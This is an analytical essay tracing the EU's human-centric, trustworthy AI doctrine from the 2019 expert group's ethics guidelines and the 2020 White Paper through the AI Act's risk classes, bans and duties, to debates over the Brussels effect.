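# Human-centric, trustworthy AI: the European Union's doctrine from the 2019 ethics guidelines to the AI Act

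## The expert group's guidelines and the White Paper, 2018 to 2020

Human-centric, trustworthy AI is the European Union's name for its approach to artificial intelligence (AI). The approach treats AI as a tool to serve people, whose dignity gives them moral primacy over it, and expects everyone who builds or uses AI to respect fundamental rights. It also holds that people with good reason to trust AI will use it more, and that European firms supplying trustworthy AI will gain a competitive edge. A group of 52 experts worked out the idea in ethics guidelines published in 2019, and the EU turned much of it into binding law with the AI Act of 2024.

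The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit, amend and adopt them. The Commission also issues papers without legal force. It uses communications to announce policy, and white papers to suggest options for legislation and invite comment. Between 2018 and 2020, the EU's doctrine on AI existed only in such papers and in the expert group's work, which was also non-binding.

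These fundamental rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has chapters on dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice. They include privacy, non-discrimination and the freedom to conduct a business. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they carry out EU law, but for the most part it does not bind private companies directly. The EU generally needs a more specific law, such as its directives against discrimination or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to make the seller of a recruitment program respect the rights of job applicants.

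### Why the Commission called in experts

In October 2017 the heads of government asked the European Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission responded in April 2018 with *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), a strategy to raise investment, prepare for changes in work and secure an ethical and legal framework. Europe lagged in private investment in AI, which the Commission put at €2.4–3.2 billion in 2016, against €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The strategy also presented the Union's values as a competitive advantage, using the GDPR, due to apply from May 2018, as its example.

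The European Commission planned ethics guidelines as a first step. It wrote that self-regulation could provide initial benchmarks, but that public authorities had to ensure the legal framework matched the Union's values. In its call for applications to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, the Commission asked for draft guidelines by the end of the year, based on fundamental rights and covering matters such as fairness, safety, transparency and the future of work. The group also had to write policy and investment recommendations.

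The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The final text followed on 8 April 2019, and its official page is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The same day, the Commission supported the main requirements in its communication *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which explained why it wanted ethical guidance on top of existing law. The Commission warned that algorithms may rely on incomplete data, attackers may tamper with them, and their decisions may be biased or wrong. Citizens would be reluctant to accept the technology if firms applied it without reflection.

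### From dignity to a checklist

The High-Level Expert Group on AI started from the rights in the Charter. These differ widely, but the group found a common root for them in human dignity, the idea that every person has an intrinsic worth which nobody may diminish. In the guidelines, "human-centric" means that the human being has "a unique status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life. That wording is from the draft, and the final version also called this status moral and inalienable. There was a precedent in the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty on biology and medicine that also rests on the primacy of the human being.

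The Commission used "human-centric" a little differently. In its communication, AI is human-centric when it serves people "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". The two senses usually agree, but a system that makes most people better off by humiliating a few would raise total well-being and still violate dignity.

In one example from the draft, the group moved from a right to a principle and then to a practice. People have worth simply as human beings (the right to dignity), so they should be free to make choices about their own lives (the principle of autonomy). They therefore need enough information to agree or refuse (the practice of informed consent).

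In the final guidelines, trustworthy AI has three components. It is lawful, complying with all applicable law. It is ethical, since law can lag behind technology or permit things that are wrong. And it is robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a well-meant system can do harm by accident. The draft had only two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and treated legality as part of ethical purpose. Although the final version lists lawfulness separately, the group mostly took it for granted and wrote about the other two.

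The ethical component rests on four principles. Respect for human autonomy rules out coercion and manipulation. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical integrity, with special care for vulnerable people. Fairness concerns the distribution of benefits and burdens, and also the chance to contest a decision. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a given result. Without that information, they could hardly contest a decision. The draft had a fifth principle, beneficence, or the duty to do good, which the final text dropped. The group took the original five from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. That project had borrowed four of them from medical ethics and added explicability.

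From the principles the group derived seven requirements, down from ten in the draft:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system, whether by stepping in on individual decisions ("human-in-the-loop"), by monitoring it in operation ("human-on-the-loop") or by deciding when to use it at all ("human-in-command").
- Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan.
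- Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and look after the quality and integrity of all the data they use.
- Transparency: developers keep records that make decisions traceable, explain them to the people concerned, and tell users that they are dealing with a machine.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those it affects.
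- Societal and environmental well-being: the assessment takes in society at large, future generations and other living beings.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

An assessment list turned each requirement into questions for developers and users of AI. More than 350 organisations tested it in the second half of 2019, and the group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. The list is a self-assessment that firms are not legally required to use, and no outside body checks their answers.

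The requirements can conflict with each other, as can the principles behind them. Correcting bias may require sensitive personal data that privacy rules protect, and predictive policing may prevent some crimes but involve surveillance that limits people's freedom. In the draft, the experts admitted that there was "no set way" to settle such conflicts and advised developers to bring in an ethicist. Under the final guidelines, which go somewhat further, developers should identify the conflict, reason about it from evidence, and document the trade-off they choose. Some rights, including dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. If no acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. This procedure leaves most of the decisions to the developer, who has a commercial interest in the result.

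### The economic premise

The European Commission wrote in its communication that "Ethical AI is a win-win proposition". It said that respect for rights matters in itself, and also helps the public accept AI and gives European companies a brand. The news report *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019) records that Commission Vice-President Andrus Ansip made the same case to the press, at a time when Europe's AI sector had fallen behind those of China and the United States.

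The Commission argued that trust would increase the uptake of AI, because people and businesses hold back from AI they distrust. It made the separate claim that uptake of trusted AI would favour European suppliers in particular, citing their reputation for safe, high-quality products. That reputation gives some reason to hope for such an advantage but does not measure it. And if everyone who sells in Europe must meet the same standard, meeting it does not set a European firm apart at home. The advantage has to come from a head start, or from customers elsewhere who will pay for European standards.

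### Red lines and long-term risks

The experts agreed on principles but disagreed over whether to rule anything out. For *No red lines*, an article that the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in English, the journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed several of the experts and examined the group's membership. By their count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobby associations. Four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told the journalists that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its own AI expert, by the trade association Digitaleurope, and by the expert group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

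One of the four ethicists was the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of drafting "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe. After several workshops they had four:

- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens
- automated identification of people by facial recognition
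- AI systems that pass themselves off as human

According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as the driving force; Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. This account comes from the side that lost, but the texts support its main point. The guidelines keep all four subjects, but as examples of "critical concerns".

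The softening had begun before the public saw a draft. The December draft already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that the members disagreed about how serious the concerns were. The draft also contradicted itself on scoring. In the chapter on rights, the experts wrote that governments should never systematically score citizens. A few pages later, they objected mainly to scoring that was disproportionate or inconsistent with fundamental rights. For narrower uses, they wanted transparency and ideally a way to opt out.

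The group worked towards consensus, as its timetable shows, so any determined bloc could keep a sentence out, even though half the seats would not have been enough to outvote everyone else. The ethicists used this power too, over the passage on long-term risks.

In the draft, that passage named three developments as improbable but potentially very harmful. Artificial consciousness might create suffering on a large scale. Artificial moral agents, acting on their own moral judgements, might make it hard to keep responsibility with humans. And a general AI that built ever more capable successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The passage argued, as in ordinary risk assessment, that a small probability of a very large harm deserves some attention, so society should invest in reducing its ignorance. In a note at the start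 of the passage, the members called it "highly controversial", said they had not agreed on it, and asked the public for views.

The final text retains a short paragraph recommending regular reassessment of long-term concerns. A footnote records that some members counted superintelligence and artificial consciousness among these concerns, while "many others consider this unrealistic". Klöver and Fanta reported that Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Metzinger himself thought the scenarios very unlikely, so the dispute was more about whether practical guidance should cover remote possibilities than about how likely they were. The mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared his disappointment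 that they were left out. The draft had assumed that all current AI was specific to one domain, which was no longer true when legislators wrote rules for general-purpose models into the AI Act.

### Metzinger's two objections

As soon as the guidelines appeared, Metzinger responded in an op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. He rejected their central term, trustworthy AI, as "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that an untrustworthy company or government would use good, robust AI to behave unethically more effectively.

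The guidelines apply trust to the whole system of people, firms, institutions and rules around the technology. The draft had already listed the objects of that trust: the technology as people build and use it, the laws that govern it, and the way businesses and public bodies run it. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for AI run by trustworthy people and organisations under trustworthy rules, and the charge that the term is nonsense fails. The practical worry remains, because most of the seven requirements describe properties of a system or its development, and an accurate, secure and well-documented surveillance tool could meet many of them while serving a bad government. Only the demands about fundamental rights and accountability address the owner's purposes, and those demands are the hardest to verify with a checklist.

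He also objected to "ethics washing", which he defined in slides for the European Parliament as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He argued that Europe needed binding and enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy.

This turned out wrong as a prediction that ethics would replace law. Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported in April 2019 that the Commission was giving itself a year to see whether companies followed the principles or regulation was necessary. The Commission published plans for mandatory rules after ten months. Three of the four red lines returned in some form in the AI Act, which does not cover military systems. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police and requires providers to disclose that a chatbot is a machine.

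The charge of delay is harder to dismiss. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time, and that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. Five years passed between the guidelines and the Act. Nobody can know how quickly a law would have come without the guidelines, and the Commission had said before the group first met that self-regulation would not be enough. But Metzinger's accusation was mainly about industry's motives, and the Act's eventual passage does not show that nobody was trying to delay it.

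### The White Paper of February 2020

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The paper announced an "ecosystem of trust", which was the outline of a law, and an "ecosystem of excellence", which included research and testing centres, training, help for small firms, and a target of more than €20 billion of investment a year over the decade.

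The Commission returned to its economic premise as the reason for legislating. It wrote that lack of trust was, along with a lack of investment and skills, "a main factor" holding back the uptake of AI, but it cited no evidence at that point. The legal case was more concrete. Laws on safety and discrimination already applied to AI, but the opacity of many systems made breaches hard to detect and prove. General product-safety law covered goods but not services, and it focused mainly on safety at the time of sale, whereas software changes afterwards. The trial of the assessment list had also shown that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. Meanwhile, Germany, Denmark and Malta were exploring or launching their own schemes, which threatened to split the single market.

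To keep the burden proportionate, the Commission proposed a risk-based approach, with mandatory requirements only for high-risk applications. An application would count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and if the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment software would not normally qualify, despite being used in healthcare, because a flaw in it would not normally pose a significant risk. Applications used in recruitment and other decisions affecting workers' rights would be high-risk in any sector, as would remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The Commission promised a broad debate about which circumstances, "if any", could justify using remote biometric identification in public places.

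For high-risk applications the Commission proposed requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, plus special rules for remote biometric identification. Providers, wherever they were based, would have to pass a conformity assessment before they sold a system in the EU. The assessment could include testing, certification and checks of the algorithms and data. Suppliers of other AI could apply for a voluntary quality label, whose conditions would bind them once they used it.

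The White Paper's proposed legal requirements restate much of the guidelines in firmer language. None of them covers societal and environmental well-being, and the Commission left privacy largely to the GDPR.

Two months later Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna and fellow member of the group, criticised the Commission's approach in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. Ethics had first served as decoration for an investment strategy, they wrote, and "now it is completely absent". They thought the division into high and low risk was too coarse because applications move between sectors and risks change over time, so an application without a high-risk label could enter Europe and cause harm later. They also objected that autonomous weapons were not mentioned and that the Commission had ignored the group's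 proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. The Commission had not even sent the experts the White Paper, and they read about it in the press.

"Completely absent" is too strong, because the Commission restated the seven requirements and the two philosophers praised the conformity assessments as the best proposal in the document, since these push developers to deal with ethics before a product reaches the market. Their criticism of the sector test is more persuasive, and the Commission had already partly conceded the point by exempting recruitment and biometric identification from it. A year earlier, Metzinger had asked for enforceable rules in place of ethical talk. The White Paper contained a first sketch of such rules but left out most of the ethical argument.

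## How the AI Act turned the principles into law, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, fourteen months after the White Paper. According to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the Commission had moved from guidance towards legislation for three reasons: legal gaps that the expert group had pointed out, civil-society organisations' demands for mandatory rules, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The two disagreed on many points, including the Act's scope and enforcement, and they added rules for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission's draft had lacked. Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May, as European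 Sources Online records, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Article 1 gives the Act several purposes, including improving how the single market works, promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and ensuring a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Article 3 of the 2024 text defines 68 terms, but not "human-centric" or "trustworthy". Both ideas appear mainly in the recitals, which explain an EU law's purpose without creating duties. One recital repeats the Commission's 2019 formula about human well-being, and another lists the expert group's seven requirements, describing them as "non-binding ethical principles". Any legal force these principles have comes from the Act's individual articles.

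### Rights in a product-safety law

Smuha describes the Act as "product safety legislation at heart". The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services move freely. It therefore treats an AI system much as older laws treat a toy or a lift. The manufacturer meets a set of requirements, assesses the product or has it assessed, attaches the CE marking, and may then sell it in every member state. Under the Act, the manufacturer must protect fundamental rights, as well as health and safety, before selling the system.

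Many of the Act's requirements are broad. Training data must be "sufficiently representative" and accuracy must reach an "appropriate" level, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European standardisation organisations, which are private bodies, write the technical standards that fill in the detail. A company that follows a standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Technical committees therefore help decide how much bias a system may show, under a doctrine that began with human dignity. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns" and no suitable standard is expected.

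A single market also needs uniform rules, so member states may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI unless the Act allows it. They may protect workers better and adopt stricter laws on remote biometric identification. Laws on employment or the protection of children also remain in force if they are not specific to AI. Outside these areas, a national parliament that finds the Act too lenient can add little to it. This matters most for the large group of systems on which the Act places almost no duties.

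Legislators based certain police rules on a separate treaty power over personal data, from which Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs. As a result, the ban on live facial recognition does not bind the Danish police, and it binds the Irish police only where Ireland has joined the related EU rules on police or judicial cooperation.

### Four classes of risk

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and sorts AI systems accordingly. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) counts four classes:

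- Unacceptable risk (Article 5). The 2024 text bans eight practices: harmful manipulation; exploiting people's age, disability or social situation; certain social scoring; predicting crimes solely from a person's profile; building face databases by untargeted scraping; inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons; inferring traits such as race or political opinions from biometric data; and live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.
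- High risk (Article 6). Annex I covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.
- Transparency risk (Article 50). People must be able to learn that they are talking to a machine, or that an image, recording or text is artificial.
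- Minimal or no risk. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, carries no new requirements apart from a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI.

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties it is €15 million or 3 per cent.

Annex III lists uses directly, without the sector test that Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had criticised in the White Paper. The Commission can add uses without a new law, provided they fall within the annex's eight areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. Changing the Act's bans requires legislation. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change them, but in July 2026 legislators added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of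 real people without their consent.

### Where the seven requirements ended up

The Act calls the person or company that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". The table shows the main counterpart in the Act to each of the seven requirements.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main articles of the Act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (design that allows oversight), 26 (competent overseers at the deployer), 5 (ban on harmful manipulation) | Binding for high-risk systems; the ban covers all systems |
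| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management), 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (quality and origin of data) | Binding for high-risk systems; privacy remains mainly with the GDPR |
| Transparency | 11–13 (documentation, logs, instructions), 26 (notice to people affected), 50 (chatbots and synthetic content), 86 (explanation of decisions) | Binding for high-risk systems and for the cases in Article 50 |
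| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (checks for bias), 16 (accessibility) | Binding for high-risk systems; involving affected groups in design is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 (codes of conduct), 40 (standards on energy use) | Largely voluntary |
| Accountability | 17–18 (quality management, records), 27 (rights impact assessment), 43 (conformity assessment), 85 (complaints), 99 (fines) | Binding, mostly for high-risk systems |

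The expert group wrote its guidelines for everyone who develops or uses AI. Most of the duties in the table bind only the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, so the principles gained legal force for a much smaller group. For other systems, the recitals encourage companies to apply the principles through voluntary codes.

The Act weakened the principle of societal and environmental well-being the most. The Commission must ask for standards that help reduce the energy high-risk systems consume, but companies need not use them. The only firmer obligation is that providers of high-risk systems must report serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident". The guidelines had asked for an assessment of a product's effects on society at large and future generations, but no article requires providers to make one. A product-safety law is poorly suited to dealing with these effects,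 since they come from many systems together and no single manufacturer controls them.

### What became of the red lines

The four red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had drafted met different fates.

| Red line | Outcome | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act | 2 |
| Scoring of citizens | Ban, limited to certain harmful scoring | 5(1)(c) |
| Automated identification by facial recognition | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions; conditions on later use | 5(1)(h), 26(10) |
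| AI that passes itself off as human | Duty to disclose | 50 |

Weapons research falls outside the Act on two grounds. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as scientific research and most development work before a product reaches the market. Legislators argued in the recitals that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The Act does cover systems sold for both military and civilian purposes.

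The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments, but it prohibits scoring people by their behaviour or personality only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. This resembles the weaker of the two positions in the expert group's draft.

Facial recognition has the longest list of conditions. Police may use it live in public places to search for missing persons or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must first have passed a law permitting this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Identifying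 someone later from recorded footage is a high-risk use and needs approval within 48 hours, unless police are first identifying a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. That is weak evidence about compliance, because many countries had yet to appoint their authorities and, according to the Commission, the rules on enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026.

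### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company develops a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates by how well they are likely to perform.

Under the 2019 guidelines, the company should check its data for traces of past discrimination, be able to explain the rankings, let a person overrule them and consult the people affected. To test for ethnic bias, it might need data on applicants' ethnicity, in which case it should weigh fairness against privacy and record its reasons. The Commission classed such tools as high-risk in the White Paper.

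Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, under employment. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that checks whether an application form is complete might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Profiling, as the GDPR defines it, includes automated predictions of someone's performance at work, so a tool that ranks candidates by predicted performance remains high-risk. If the tool also inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews, it could fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

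The provider must then do the following:

1. Identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct bias. The Act settles part of the conflict with privacy here: the provider may process sensitive data such as ethnicity if no other data would do, under strict security and with deletion afterwards.
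3. Build in automatic logs and controls that let a person disregard or reverse a ranking, and help that person resist the habit of accepting whatever the machine recommends.
4. Write technical documentation, and instructions that state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
5. Assess conformity, sign a declaration, attach the CE marking and register the tool in an EU database.

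For recruitment tools, the provider carries out the fifth step itself, without an independent body. This resembles the voluntary checklist of 2020, but under the Act the provider must keep the documentation for ten years, an authority can demand it, and failures can lead to a recall or a fine.

The employer has separate duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must follow the tool's instructions for use, assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the tool, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. If the tool also affects existing staff, for example in promotions, the employer must inform them and their representatives beforehand. Older duties to consult staff still apply, as the Commission's *Recital 92* page confirms. A rejected applicant can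 ask the employer for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Austrian regulator, RTR, describes this right in *Deployer obligations*.

Legislators have since postponed the high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which goes by the name of the Digital Omnibus on AI, so none of them applies to such a tool before 2 December 2027.

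### Trustworthy, or merely acceptable?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, the Oxford scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) criticised the Act's central idea, arguing that the EU had come to equate trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The Commission's proposal would ban systems with unacceptable risks and require high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment to earn "a high level of trustworthiness". After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they concluded that this view of trust was simplistic and that the EU was "overselling its regulatory ambition". In an earlier version, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people's trust might not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use, so they could rely on a certified system that does not deserve it or avoid one that does.

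The final text supports that reading. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. Since the provider runs the risk management, it makes the first judgement, and the job applicants who bear the risk have no formal part in it. The article also covers only risks that better design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. An employer who fills a post using the system's ranking alone may harm applicants in ways that no design choice would fix.

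However, the law has to accept some risk. Every method of choosing among applicants, including interviews, produces some mistakes, so a law that tolerated no risk would ban them all. Article 5 of the Act also prohibits some practices outright. The criticism is therefore more convincing as an objection to who decides which risks are acceptable than as an objection to using acceptability as a test.

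*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading. Few people can examine an AI system themselves, so they rely on signs that someone else has done so, as they do with lifts. The CE marking is such a sign, and regulators oversee its accuracy. But the marking is only as reliable as the check behind it, and the seller of the recruitment tool awards the marking to itself. *Beyond trustworthy AI* adds that the Act has no explicit policy goal concerning human trust. Providers could meet every requirement without making the public more willing to use AI, the effect the Commission had promised.

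### Police, borders and remedies

Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now have directed much of their criticism at the exceptions for police and migration authorities. The Act contains several. The ban on live biometric identification applies to publicly accessible places, and the recitals exclude border control points from that term. The ban on emotion recognition protects employees and students but not people questioned by the police or applying for asylum. The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Two people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but national or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

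In these areas, the state has the most power over the individual, and the person affected can least easily refuse. The expert group had asked for special care for vulnerable people, but the safeguards here are weaker than that principle suggests. Most such uses are still high-risk, so the duties on data, logs and human oversight apply. Member states can also refuse to authorise live facial recognition at all.

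Smuha notes that some consider the Act "woefully insufficient" and others too burdensome, and she finds valid concerns on both sides. Defenders can point to the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before using most systems on the Annex III list, public bodies and private providers of public services must describe who will be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Banks that score borrowers and insurers that price life or health cover have the same duty. A public hospital that uses a tool to rank job applicants must carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool does not have to. Article 27 also doesn't say when a deployer must abandon its plan, as the guidelines did.

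Anyone who has grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The Act doesn't provide compensation, so a rejected job applicant has to seek it under older law. The GDPR still gives people rights over decisions made solely by machines, and equality law still forbids employers to discriminate, whatever software they use. The usual obstacle is proof, as the Commission recognised in 2020. The provider's bias tests and the employer's logs could supply some of the evidence. Applicants have no general right to see them, but public bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law can request the documentation through the market surveillance authority.

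## The Brussels effect and the charge that the rules stifle innovation, 2020 to 2026

The Commission had promised that trustworthy AI would give European firms a competitive edge. Leading politicians also expected the rest of the world to follow Europe's rules. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission President, and Angela Merkel, then German Chancellor, both called for a "GDPR for AI". The two hopes depend on each other. European firms have a head start if other countries adopt similar rules, but otherwise they bear costs at home that their rivals avoid in their own markets.

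### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She distinguishes two forms. In the *de facto* effect, companies apply EU rules to their products worldwide because one version is cheaper than several. In the *de jure* effect, other governments pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already meet the EU's rules want their domestic rivals to meet them too.

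For the *de facto* effect, Bradford lists five conditions:

- Market size: the EU market is too valuable for foreign companies to give up.
- Regulatory capacity: the EU has the expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them.
- Strict standards: a company that meets the EU's rules thereby meets most others.
- Inelastic targets: the rules attach to something that cannot move away, such as consumers living in Europe. Capital, by contrast, can leave.
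- Non-divisibility: making different versions for different markets is illegal, impractical or too expensive.

Data protection largely met all five conditions. Companies could not move European consumers elsewhere, and many rebuilt their databases and consent procedures to comply with the GDPR. After that, they had little reason to run a second, laxer system for other countries.

AI clearly meets the first and third conditions. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) noted that the European market is large and that multinational companies supply much of it. They also expected the EU's rules to be especially strict. They rated the EU's regulatory capacity as high, but that rating looks more doubtful now that the technical standards and many national authorities have arrived late.

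The fourth condition holds only in part. A company cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act covers anyone who sells in the EU, but it can keep a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a model that handled both images and text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Siegmann and Anderljung tie the condition to demand. If compliance makes a product more expensive or worse and customers turn away, the European market shrinks and a company loses less by leaving it.

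Most of the disagreement concerns the fifth condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) holds that AI compliance is easier to split by market than data protection was, because a seller can build the model once, which is the expensive part, use it everywhere, and supply risk assessments and full documentation only to European customers. Iradukunda (2025) argued the opposite for the most capable models, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much.

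Both can be right about different duties. The seller of a tool that ranks job applicants could provide its EU declaration and instructions only in Europe, but if it has retrained the tool on more representative data, it has little reason to sell the older, more biased version elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for the costly case in which a developer must make a fundamental change early on and then maintain two versions.

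### What researchers expected

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act. They expected companies to sell, outside Europe, EU-compliant medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal software. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, whose markets are more regional. High-risk systems would make up only an estimated 5–15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

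They also suggested that governments might copy the Act because they think it is a good law, encounter it in international negotiations, adjust to what their exporters already do, or face pressure through trade rules. They considered China more likely than the United States to borrow from the Act, though not to borrow its protections against the state.

In *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, predicted that the Act would influence AI in internationally traded products and on platforms that operate across borders, such as LinkedIn. He expected it to change software built for one client or one country much less.

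In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued that the Act could weaken the EU's wider aims by spreading abroad a product-safety approach that protects fundamental rights poorly. Inside the EU, the Charter, the GDPR and equality law make up for some of its gaps. A country that copies the Act without such laws gets the conformity assessment but little of the protection those laws provide.

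In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum (2025) proposed that mutual learning, in which governments try different rules, watch each other and revise, describes how AI rules spread better than one-way export does. The EU has learned from others too, since legislators aligned the Act's definition of an AI system with the OECD's.

### Who has copied the Act

Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, found few countries imitating the AI Act. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled. Peru had passed two laws that echoed the Act, though analysts doubted it could enforce them. Norway was incorporating the Act itself, but it belongs to the single market through a separate agreement, so its adoption is weak evidence that other countries find the rules persuasive. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia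 and New Zealand preferred existing law, sector-specific guidance or voluntary frameworks.

Bologa gives several explanations. The Act is a complicated mix of product audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes. The EU legislated before international talks on AI had settled much. Companies must pay for conformity assessment before they launch a product. And many governments see more benefit than risk in AI, whereas nearly all agree that privacy needs protection. That difference in attitude seems the most important, because even a simpler and cheaper law would not appeal to a government that wants fewer rules.

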